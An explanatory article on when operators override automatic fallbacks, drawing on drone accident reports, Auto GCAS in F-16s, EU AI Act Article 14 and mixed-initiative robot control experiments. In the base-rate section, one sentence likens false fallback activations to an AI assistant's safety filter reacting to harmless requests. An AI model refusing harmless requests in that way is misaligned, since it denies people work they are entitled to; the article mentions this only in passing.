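On 29 June 2022, a pilot was filming races at the Henley Royal Regatta in England with an Alta X, a quadcopter that weighed 28 kilograms with its camera. The maker had set the low-voltage warning at 44 volts and told pilots to land as soon as possible at that level. According to *Freefly Systems Inc. Alta X* (2023), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the pilot had lowered the warning to 42 volts based on his own experience. He had also planned to change the batteries after every third flight, but this was the sixth flight on the same set, and he could not remember checking the voltage before take-off.

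He turned back as soon as the warning came. The drone had almost reached its landing pontoon when it stopped responding and fell about 50 metres onto a private boat with six people on board. One of its batteries came to rest between two passengers. Nobody was hurt, but the AAIB thought the drone would probably have killed anyone it struck.

The pilot told investigators that he had wanted to "keep the client happy and not miss filming races", and suggested that fatigue might also have contributed. He had some justification for his lower warning level. The maker had based the 44-volt figure on an aircraft near its maximum weight of about 35 kilograms, and described it as conservative for lighter aircraft. It knew of operators who flew without a payload for about 15 minutes after reaching that level. But those drones weighed 10.4 kilograms, and the maker had published no performance data for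 flying below 44 volts. The AAIB concluded that the pilot might have landed safely with the recommended setting.

Compliance means little on its own, as the two pilots show. The Dutch pilot had chosen a warning level that gave him time to respond, but he ignored the warning. The Henley pilot obeyed his immediately, but by then it was too late.

The Docklands accident involved far more drones. On 14 July 2023, a pilot in Melbourne launched 500 of them for a light show over the harbour. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, says that the crew measured a wind of 7 metres per second on the ground thirteen minutes before the launch. The drones' limit was 8, and the pilot pointed out that nobody had tested for gusts at the altitude of the show. The co-pilot replied that the wind was only gusting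 and that they just had to get off the ground.

Several pressures had built up by then. The port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes, the client kept asking whether the show would go ahead, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to see it. The co-pilot was also the operator's chief remote pilot, so he outranked the pilot, who was supposed to be in charge of the flight. The pilot had flown more than 30 shows without incident and said the operator had never had to cancel one because of wind.

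Within 20 seconds of the launch command taking effect, the control computer showed a wind speed of 9.9 metres per second, and the reading later reached 18.5. Neither pilot knew that the computer displayed the wind speed, and it gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The pilot said afterwards that he would probably have ended the show if he had known. Launching in an unknown wind was therefore a deliberate risk, but continuing after the wind passed the limit was closer to carrying on unaware.

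As the drones drifted out of position and collided, the pilot ordered them all to hold where they were and tried to bring back those with the worst faults one by one. He did not recall the whole swarm because the drones could not detect one another, and a mass return would probably have caused many more collisions. But their motors were too weak to hold position in that wind, and most sank towards the harbour. The operator lost 427 of the 500 in the water, and divers later recovered 236. This pilot was trying to get his drones home, the opposite of what the Dutch pilot did, but the ATSB found similar pressure behind the decision to launch.

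### How often do operators override successfully?

Accident reports cannot show why some operators cancel a fallback they have understood, because they leave out pilots who cancel a return, finish the job and land safely. The AAIB's list of minor drone investigations for June and July 2023, for example, includes drones that hit a building, some bushes and a handrail on an oil platform, but a list of that kind would not include an uneventful override. Orasanu and Martin likewise said they had no way of knowing how often airline crews had continued in very similar circumstances without harm.

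This gap affects any judgement of how dangerous overriding is. If pilots at the Dutch operator cancelled three low-battery returns that summer and lost two drones as a result, overriding would look extremely risky for the drone. If they cancelled three hundred and lost two, the risk would be below one per cent each time, and pilots would have had plenty of experience to persuade them that it was safe. The Board's report is compatible with either number. Judging whether a given override was worth its risk would take a further calculation, starting from a figure of this kind.

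Orasanu and Martin suggested looking for the same warning signs in incident reports from flights that did not end in an accident. That would broaden the sample, though crews usually file such reports because something worried them. Researchers could get closer to a rate with flight logs that recorded every automatic return, whether the pilot cancelled it, how much charge was left and how the flight ended. The logs would have to include ordinary flights, and researchers would need copies kept on the ground, since a drone's log can be lost with it. At Henley, the flight logs stored on the Alta X went into the Thames with the aircraft.

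Logs would still not show why a pilot pressed cancel. Researchers could ask pilots in an anonymous survey, and also ask whether they had lowered a warning level beforehand, but the answers would depend on the pilots' memory and their willingness to admit going against the maker's advice. It would be better to combine the two methods by sampling cancelled returns from the logs, including the many that presumably ended well, and interviewing those pilots within a few days about what they had seen and what they had still hoped to finish.

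## When is overriding right, and who should have the last word?

An operator may be right to cancel a fallback, because the fallback can itself be mistaken or dangerous. The Dutch pilot who lost his drone in 2023 should probably have accepted the return he cancelled. Automatic behaviour contributed to several British accidents, however, although the pilots could seldom tell in time.

### Fallbacks that made things worse

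In the early hours of 18 January 2018, a pilot launched a Skyranger quadcopter in Brixton, south London. According to the AAIB's *Aeryon Skyranger R60, SR9112798* (2019), the drone began to drift in strong wind at about 50 metres, and the control unit displayed two options, "Home and Land" and "Ignore". The drone drifted out of sight over a five-storey building, and because the pilot had chosen neither option, the software started a return to home. Because of a programming error, the software treated the drone's current position as home and began to land it there. The drone hit a treetop and broke up on the ground about 30 metres from its take-off point.

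The manufacturer had known about the error since December 2016 and had a correction ready in June 2017. It waited until 8 January 2018, ten days before the accident, to release the correction because it thought the error was too rare to put operators at undue risk. The operator did not know about the error or the correction.

This pilot would have been right to override. The AAIB thought that if he had kept the drone in sight, its behaviour should have been obvious to him and he should have been able to fly it home by hand or land it somewhere safe. But he lost sight of the drone and then lost the radio link, so he could not exercise his right to take over.

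A fallback can also come too late. On 20 October 2018, an emergency-services drone was hovering 51 metres above its take-off point in central Manchester, and its controller showed just over 12 minutes of flight time left. Its two batteries were both at 17.6 volts, but one showed 68 per cent charge and the other zero. Seven seconds later the first reading also fell to zero and an automatic landing began. The drone lost all power less than 2.5 seconds after that. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210 RTK* (2019) traces the accident to a battery that greatly overstated its charge. The decision to land was correct, but neither obeying nor overriding it could have helped. Similar false readings preceded several other accidents, according to the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019), and the manufacturer knew of a handful of cases worldwide.

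The same type of drone had failed in the opposite way in Jersey ten months earlier. According to the AAIB (2018), the display on that training flight also showed 12 minutes remaining when a low-voltage warning appeared and all four motors stopped. They restarted a second later, too late to prevent the crash. The Aviation Safety Network adds that the manufacturer knew of a firmware problem that cut the power because the system wrongly treated the battery as too low.

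Sometimes a fail-safe triggers correctly, but the manoeuvre is dangerous because of what surrounds the drone. In AOPA's *When fail-safes become unsafe*, the drone builder Gordon Relyea describes flying a test aircraft through gaps in the lower branches of trees. He lost track of the distance and passed the limit he had programmed. The drone climbed to five metres, headed straight for home and hit the trees before he could cancel the return. He now advises pilots to choose a fallback for each phase of a flight. Close to people or obstacles, for example, it may be safest for the drone to hover and sound an alarm at the control station.

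A return may also have taken a drone into power lines in Surrey in November 2024. CHIRP's *The perils of unintentional BVLOS* (2025), a bulletin from a British confidential reporting programme, reprints an official summary in which a mapping drone behaved erratically, did not respond to the return command and came down in a field. After looking at the flight logs, CHIRP's advisory board instead thought the drone had probably hit something after the pilot pressed the return button, apparently a cable in its path as it climbed to its preset return height. The pilot started this return himself, so it was not strictly a fallback, but an automatic return with the same height setting would presumably have hit the same cable.

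### An override that nobody intended

On 19 November 2020 in Poole, on the south coast of England, a police drone pilot cancelled a return to home that he badly wanted. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) describes the flight in detail. One of the drone's two batteries lost its connection 24 seconds after take-off. The software switched to a reduced mode, not mentioned in the user manual, that limited the drone's tilt to about 15 degrees instead of the usual 25. A quadcopter has to tilt to move, so this lowered its top speed. The forecast wind was 24 miles per hour, but the actual wind was mostly between 25 and 35 and peaked at 39.

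As the drone drifted away, the pilot pressed the return button several times. The return eventually seemed to start, but the drone came no closer. He then switched to sport mode, which normally allows a steeper tilt and which the police emergency procedure suggested for strong winds. The switch cancelled the return. He pressed the button again and the observer tried from a second controller, but neither could restart the return. The drone went out of sight, lost its link, began an automatic landing and hit the wall of a house before coming to rest on a first-floor balcony.

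The emergency procedure told pilots to consider sport mode first and then activate the return, but this pilot found that he could not start a return from sport mode.

A log of his commands might look like the Dutch pilot's, although he wanted the drone to come home. The cancellation probably made no difference to the outcome, because the tilt limit also applied in sport mode and kept the drone from making headway against the wind. The AAIB calculated that without the limit, the drone could have made progress towards home at least some of the time.

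The pilot had legal and technical authority over the drone but lacked the information to use that authority well. The app showed the same message, without a sound, when the wind reached 10 metres per second and when it reached the manufacturer's limit of 12, advising him both times to fly with caution. The AAIB recommended a message telling pilots to land as soon as possible, an audible alert, and an explanation in the manual of the tilt limit.

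CHIRP's bulletin includes an American case in which one fallback prevented another from working. A pilot inspecting a power line had lost sight of his drone when its battery reached 20 per cent, the level at which it was set to land automatically. He pressed the return button, not realising that the drone was already descending. It continued down and landed in a tree about 1,700 feet from its launch point.

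### When does it pay to cancel?

Most pilots who receive a low-battery message cannot know whether they are in a Brixton or simply need to go home. The sensible choice depends on how often the fallback is right and what each kind of mistake would cost. The following example uses invented numbers. Real danger occurs in 1 flight in 100, and the fallback starts in 95 per cent of dangerous flights and 2 per cent of safe ones. Over 10,000 flights, this gives:

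| Kind of flight | Flights | Fallback starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 |

Only 95 of the 293 activations, about 32 per cent, are responses to real danger. The detector is quite accurate, but there are 99 safe flights for every dangerous one, so even occasional false alarms outnumber the correct activations. The same can happen when an AI assistant's safety filter reacts to harmless requests.

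Suppose complying loses the mission's whole value, V. Cancelling loses nothing if the alarm is false and L if it is real. The expected loss from cancelling is therefore 0.32 × L, so cancelling is the better choice only if V is greater than that.

If L is £10,000, the dividing line is about £3,200. A pilot on a mission worth £1,000 should comply, because cancelling would save £1,000 at an average cost of £3,200. A pilot on a mission worth £5,000 should cancel, and would gain about £1,800 on average. That pilot would still lose the drone in roughly one cancellation out of three, so a crash would not show that the decision was wrong.

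A quick check can change which decision is right. Suppose the pilot can look at a separate voltage reading that is normal in 90 per cent of false activations and 10 per cent of real ones. If the reading is normal, the chance of real danger falls from 32 to about 5 per cent, and even the £1,000 mission is worth continuing. If it is abnormal, the chance rises to about 81 per cent and both pilots should go home. A pilot who cancels without looking misses information that could have justified the decision.

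The model's largest omission is harm to third parties. Suppose one crash in 100 causes a serious injury, costing £2 million. This adds £20,000 to the average loss and raises the dividing line to about £9,700, so the £5,000 mission should now stop. The pilot or client gets the benefit of finishing, while strangers bear much of the risk. A pilot who considers only the price of the drone will cancel the automatic return too often.

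Complying can be dangerous too, as Brixton shows. If the return has an expected cost C, cancelling it is the better choice when V + C is greater than 0.32 × L. The model also treats the mission as a total loss if the pilot complies, which is too pessimistic when a fresh battery is ready, and assumes that ignoring a real danger always destroys the drone. If that happened only half the time, the dividing line would fall to £1,600. The hardest problem is that nobody has reliable values for most of these numbers.

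### How false activations affect the next decision

Operators learn something about a fallback's accuracy from using it. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had participants work on another task while dealing with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine. The others responded to all of the alarms or none.

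Matching is a poor strategy unless the operator has some way to tell which alarms are real. In the invented example, an operator who matches would comply with about a third of the activations. On £1,000 missions this would cost around £2,500 per activation on average, compared with £1,000 for always complying. On £5,000 missions it would cost about £3,800, compared with £3,200 for always cancelling.

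What pilots learn from experience is also biased, because a pilot who cancels always finds out whether the danger was real, while one who goes home usually doesn't. With the invented numbers, about 31 per cent of pilots who cancel their first three activations would see nothing go wrong, which would give them some reason to think that the fallback is oversensitive. This is one way the past success described by Orasanu and Martin could lead to a habit of cancelling.

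While false activations discourage people from obeying a fallback, a missed danger like the one in Manchester gives them a reason to stop relying on it to activate when needed. They may then have to keep checking the battery themselves, which takes attention away from the task.

Distrust can also spread from a faulty system to a reliable one. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research into this "pull-down effect" among fighter pilots. The researchers gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, but found no significant evidence that this changed the pilots' trust. If the effect is general, a return to home that often starts for no reason could make pilots less willing to obey a reliable collision warning. This was only one study, and the researchers wanted others to repeat it in different settings.

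### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and gives control back. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) dates the system's development to 1983 or earlier and says that it "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite its potential to save lives.

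Poor statistics also delayed it. In Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article, the pilot and physician Pete Mapes recalls reviewing the programme in 2003, after it had been halted. The study he received had no denominators, so he matched the accident reports with flying hours. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. His results helped persuade the Air Force to install the system, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

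**How it decides.** The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to avoid it. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. The designers gave it three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or aircraft.
2. Do not interfere with the mission.
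3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last among the collision-avoidance system's priorities because pilots who find the system unbearable can switch it off, and then it protects nobody. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the engineers put the second rule into practice. Test pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

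The engineers used these flights to find the point at which an automatic recovery would no longer annoy a pilot. The system has to act between that point and the last moment at which a maximum-performance recovery would just clear the ground, a short period they called the *nuisance budget*. Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but a height that is comfortable in level flight may be fatal in a steep dive. Measuring it in time accounts for how fast the aircraft is approaching the ground.

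Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, because a gentle climb would have to start much earlier, when they might still be planning to pull up themselves. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) expresses this as a mathematical condition. An activation counts as nuisance-free only if at least one control input reaches its maximum permitted size before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. Software that can avoid the ground without using full control could have waited longer to intervene.

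Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it could avoid false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the familiar wings-level pull-up, and two arrowheads on the head-up display that move toward each other as an activation approaches. The arrowheads helped them anticipate what the system would do, which should reduce automation surprise.

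The study is qualitative, and its participants were unusual because they were test pilots who had experienced the system repeatedly in planned flights. It had also been built around the judgement of pilots like them. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers, attributed part of the system's success to a close match between the engineers' culture and that of the test pilots. Front-line pilots might be harder to convince, so Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Their questions covered the system's reputation and its effect on how the pilots flew, among other things.

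Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can get. Its design assumes that pilots will fly as they did without it.

In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 G, and his F-16 dived from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor could only shout at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began a climb. The first pilot it saved was making a strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so it can also interrupt a pilot busy with a task. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* cites a later count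 by the manufacturer of at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

These pilots might have survived without Auto GCAS, since some pilots do recover without it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet in an F-16 that lacked the system. He woke after repeated calls from his wingman and landed safely. If a system had intervened early in that fall, it might have been credited with saving him. Because Auto GCAS activates only when almost nothing else can prevent a crash, its activations are better evidence of lives saved than those of a system that intervenes earlier.

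The test record is also impressive. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries are treated as independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95 per cent confidence. But test flights are not a random sample of combat flying, and neither the failure rate nor the number of saves measures how often the system activates needlessly in service.

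Early evidence on automatic ground collision avoidance in light aircraft is mixed. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it prevented a collision in 98.5 per cent of them. When they ran it on recorded data from over 8,000 real flights, it would have taken over unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of them, especially around airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose.

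If danger occurred in 1 flight in 100, as in the invented example, only about 3 per cent of this version's activations would be warranted. A pilot would soon learn to switch it off. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) reported few nuisance activations in 53 test flights of a related NASA system. At Hook and colleagues' rate, about 16 of those flights would have included one. The tuning, the flying and the use of recorded data could each explain the difference, but the result suggests that the problem can be solved.

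### The pilot's case and the machine's case

Auto GCAS takes control without permission, but the pilot keeps final authority. Pilots can turn it off, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also mentions an override function. In Mercier and colleagues' terms, the pilot and the system can each pre-empt the other. They could therefore struggle over the controls, but the manoeuvre is short and the system then gives control back.

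Airline pilots make the strongest case for giving humans the last word. Their international federation, IFALPA, argues in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) that pilots should be able to take full control whenever they want. If the automation reconfigures itself in a way that affects the flight path, IFALPA says pilots should be able to undo the change immediately when it is wrong or safety requires it. It also says they should be able to disconnect a malfunctioning system completely, without needing exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

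The main argument for giving the human the last word is that software cannot always detect its own mistakes. The Skyranger's software could not detect that its home position was wrong, but a person watching the drone could have seen the error at once. More sensors would catch some of these errors, but designers cannot anticipate all of them. A person who can override the software can judge the situation without depending on the same faulty data.

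But it only helps if the person is well informed and able to act. IFALPA accepts this, and asks for clear indications of what the automation is doing and for training in how it works. The Poole pilot had neither a warning about the tilt limit nor a manual that mentioned it. In another British accident, at Wallsend in 2019, a compass error left a drone in a mode that required manual control. The AAIB found that both pilots present had relied mainly on automated flight. By the time they realised the drone was not responding to the return command, it had drifted out of sight, and it hit a house.

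US regulators make a similar assumption about people in their rule for airliner flight guidance systems, published in the eCFR. The rule limits how hazardous a malfunction can be, assuming that the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". That assumption would not have held for the student pilot, who was unconscious and had less than four seconds to live.

The case for giving the machine priority is therefore clearest when the operator is incapacitated. *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, describes systems that can change an aircraft's path without crew input. They serve mainly as safety nets in emergencies such as pilot incapacitation. Including an override button does no harm in this situation, because an unconscious pilot cannot use it.

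Disorientation is a harder case because the pilot is awake and may feel certain that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving. He may therefore override Auto GCAS when he most needs it. Removing the override would protect him but would endanger a pilot whose system has a faulty terrain map. Which design saves more lives depends on how often disoriented pilots override the system and how often its map is faulty. A test record without failures supports giving the system the last word only if the system is just as reliable in service.

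Comparing what could be lost by overriding with what could be lost by complying helps explain why the same answer may not suit every system. When Auto GCAS activates, the danger is almost certainly real, the likely loss is a pilot's life, and complying takes a few seconds and perhaps means giving up an attack run, so an override would be very hard to justify. A drone's low-battery return may start with minutes to spare and end the whole mission, and the pilot may know about an obstacle on the way home. There is more reason to let that pilot cancel the return, and more time to decide.

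Designers can also make an override available without making it effortless. EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, part of the European rules for large aeroplanes, requires that the crew be able to silence an alert caused by a fault, but that the control not be so handy that they use it by accident. The button that cancels a DJI drone's return has no comparable protection.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

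The European Union's AI Act comes down on the side of human authority, with some qualifications. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for problems;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output;
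- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

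Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the systems in this section. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, such as Auto GCAS in a fighter. For drones under EU aviation law, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules, but Article 14 does not bind the drones' manufacturers directly.

It is also unclear how much the article would help someone who wants to cancel a fallback. A stop button halts the machine, but an operator who cancels a return wants it to continue. The right to override an output might cover this, but the article does not mention fallbacks. It also does not always give the person the final say, since the requirement depends on what is appropriate and proportionate. A provider could reasonably argue that an automatic landing with no charge left should not have a cancel button.

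The requirement for a safe state is especially hard to meet in the air, because stopping a drone's motors can make it fall. In June 2020, a pilot in Crawley accidentally operated the emergency cut-out while trying to clear an unfamiliar icon from his screen, according to the AAIB (2021). The motors stopped and the drone fell about 70 feet into a pond. In March 2025, a display drone in Durham left its permitted area because of faulty position data. Its motors cut out automatically at 196 metres, and the AAIB found that it had landed 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear. Either drone could have badly hurt anyone underneath.

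## What happens when operator and robot can each take control from the other?

Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter for a few seconds and then gives it back. With some ground robots, either the software or the operator can take over at any point in a mission. Roboticists call this mixed-initiative control, and Mercier and colleagues describe each side as able to pre-empt the other. Whether this helps depends largely on how well the software times its takeovers.

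### How the software decides to switch

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built such a system for a small wheeled robot. In remote driving, the operator steers with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks a point on a map and the robot drives there by itself. The operator can switch between the two modes with a button. A program called the control switcher can do the same, in either direction, when the robot seems to be making poor progress.

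The switcher judges progress by subtracting the robot's actual speed from its expected speed. A route planner works out the shortest path to the destination and the forward speed the robot should have along it. The planner uses only a map made beforehand, which leaves out any obstacles that have appeared since, so the expected speed is an optimistic upper limit. The difference between the two speeds can be at most 0.1 metres per second, because the robot cannot change speed by more than that at once.

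A robot that hesitates for a moment should not lose its driver, so the switcher smooths the differences over time:

new average = 0.06 × latest difference + 0.94 × previous average

The first version of the switcher changed the driver when this average passed 0.07 metres per second. If a robot that has been keeping pace suddenly stops, the average reaches only 0.046 after ten updates and passes 0.07 at the twentieth, so a short pause does not trigger a switch.

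Chiou and colleagues set both numbers by replaying recordings of an earlier experiment in which only operators could switch. They chose the values that best reproduced the moments when the operators had switched.

Even so, this version switched far too often in a pilot trial. The researchers replaced the single threshold with fuzzy-logic rules, which let a value belong partly to two categories, such as "medium" and "large". The new switcher does nothing if the average is small or medium. If the average is large, it changes the driver unless the robot is reversing, since a reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight spot. By the published definitions, "large" starts to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 metres per second, barely above the old threshold, so the exception for reversing may explain much of the improvement.

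### A simulated robot and some practised operators

Chiou and colleagues had sixteen people drive a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner made autonomous driving worse. In another, the operators had to say whether pairs of pictures showed the same three-dimensional object, which left them little attention for driving. Each person did one run in which either the operator or the software could switch control, and one in which only the software could. The researchers compared these with runs the same people had done seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch control.

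| Average per run | Only operator switches | Either switches | Only software switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion time (performance) | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Collisions (performance) | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time to judge ten pairs (secondary task) | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Errors in judging pairs (secondary task) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Workload questionnaire score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
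| Switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

When only the operator could switch, both tasks took significantly longer and the operator's workload was significantly higher. The differences in collisions and errors were not significant.

Practice probably explains a good part of this. When either side could switch, the software made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four of the sixteen people it made none. One switch seems unlikely to have saved 44 seconds. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped, but also suggest that operators could concentrate on the pictures because they expected the software to step in. One participant was confident that the robot would still "do something meaningful" if left completely alone.

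The two later runs make a fairer comparison because the researchers varied their order. Letting both the operator and the software switch control, rather than the software alone, saved another 18 seconds but raised the workload score by about four points. So the operator's judgement improved performance, but having to think about switching made the job feel harder.

### When the operator had a different goal

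The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of them from the first experiment, searched three areas for a victim and a hazard sign. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each area, the operators had to sketch what they had found on a floor plan. Everyone did three runs, and the researchers varied the order to balance out practice effects.

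| Average per run | Remote driving only | Only operator switches | Either switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion time (performance) | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions (performance) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time spent sketching (secondary task) | 60.3 s | 54.0 s | 54.8 s |
| Errors in sketches (secondary task) | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Workload questionnaire score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
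| Switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operators who could switch control between themselves and the robot finished significantly faster, and with a lower workload, than those who could only steer. Letting the software switch control as well added no measurable benefit. Those runs took 22 seconds longer on average than runs in which only the operator could switch, but the difference was not significant.

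Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a *conflict for control*, in which operator and software keep overriding each other. The operators were supposed to stop in the middle of each area, where they could see everything, but some drove closer to a hazard sign to read it or see it in better light. The planner's destination was still the middle of the area, so the switcher detected poor progress and switched to autonomy. The operator, who had not finished, then took back control. The switcher could not act again for a couple of seconds after each change, but that was too short to prevent the conflict.

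An unmapped box that narrowed the entrance to one office caused similar trouble. Operators struggled to get past it, but the planner's expected speed there was still the normal one, so careful driving registered as poor driving. The switcher then changed to autonomous navigation, even though the researchers had placed the box there to hinder that mode.

The switch counts are consistent with this account. Of the 15.1 switches on average, the software made 3.4 and the operators made 11.7, which is 2.6 more than when only they could switch. The increase could come from operators reversing about three in four of the software's changes, but averages are not enough to confirm this. People also took longer when the software switched more often (a correlation of 0.68). Conflict may have slowed them down, or the software may have stepped in more for people who were already slow.

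These operators had much better alerts than those in the Toulouse experiment. When the software switched modes, an aircraft-style alarm sounded, a synthetic voice announced the new mode and a notice appeared on the screen, so anyone who took the robot back had almost certainly noticed the change. A louder alarm would not have helped, because the software lacked information about the operator's goal, whereas in Toulouse the operator lacked information about the battery.

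Many participants said that they generally trusted the switcher because some of its changes made sense, but that they felt restricted and sometimes found it intrusive. Others thought it redundant because they could easily switch for themselves. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* that such reactions depend on whether a person sees the robot as a tool or as a teammate. They suggest that people argue with a tool about how to do the task, while disagreement with a teammate becomes more personal. Their project was about assessing threats, and it is not yet known whether the idea explains conflicts over control with a joypad.

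### Giving the software information about the operator

The software may misjudge operators because it has no information about what they are doing. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added two sources of this information to Chiou and colleagues' switcher. A webcam tracks the angle of the operator's head to tell whether they are paying attention to the screen. A second program uses the robot's direction and its distance to each possible goal to estimate where the operator is heading.

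The new controller works through its rules in order of importance:

- If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, it leaves the robot in autonomy.
- If the operator is looking away during remote driving, it changes to autonomy if the robot is moving or the operator is not exploring.
- If the operator seems to be exploring something during remote driving, it leaves them in control.
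- Otherwise, it applies the old rules about progress.

Thirteen people used both the old and the new controller, in varying order, to explore a simulated disaster site. These were the average results per run:

| Measure | Old switcher | New controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Collisions (performance) | 1.23 | 0.23 |
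| Completion time (performance) | 283 s | 272 s |
| Workload questionnaire score | 43.7 | 40.0 |
| Switches by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All switches | 28.15 | 16.38 |

The reductions in conflicts, collisions and switches were significant, but those in completion time and workload were not. The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which would not be significant, but this is probably a misprint because the test statistic corresponds to 0.023. Eight people had at least one collision with the old switcher, and three did with the new controller. Panagopoulos and colleagues think conflicts caused many of the collisions, because operators were trying to avoid obstacles while the software kept changing who was driving.

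The switches that the new software still made seem to have been as contentious as the old software's. The experimenters counted about 0.85 conflicts per switch with the old software and 0.86 with the new, while the participants' own counts give 0.77 and 0.69. These ratios are rough because one conflict can involve several switches, but they suggest that the new controller reduced conflict mainly by switching less often, and not by getting much better at choosing moments when the operator would welcome a change.

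The approach is also limited to goals already on the program's list, so an operator who drives over to look at something unexpected may still seem to be making poor progress.

### Who should start the switch?

In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2025) compared switching by the operator with switching by the robot. Participants moved a robot around a simulated office, either driving it remotely or monitoring it, while doing a second task. They performed more efficiently and had a lower workload when the robot started the switches, but had better situation awareness when they started the switches themselves.

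The workload result agrees with Chiou and colleagues' simulation, in which people found the runs easiest when only the software could switch. The loss of awareness matters more for fallbacks. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, counts changes of control among the most demanding events for a supervisor. It warns of mode errors and of a loss of engagement that makes people slow to step in. A design that spares operators the decision to switch may therefore leave them less prepared for a return to base. However, Arie and colleagues measured participants' perceived awareness, and people can misjudge how much they have noticed.

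Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, weigh the benefit of switching control against the burden of doing so. Suppose the robot is driving itself. Let D be the future benefit to the team if the human drove instead, H the burden on the human of taking over, and p the probability that the human exercises the override. An attempt to take over is worthwhile if p × D is at least H. If H is 2, an alert operator with a p of 0.8 should step in once D reaches 2.5. For a tired operator with a p of 0.2, D would have to reach 10.

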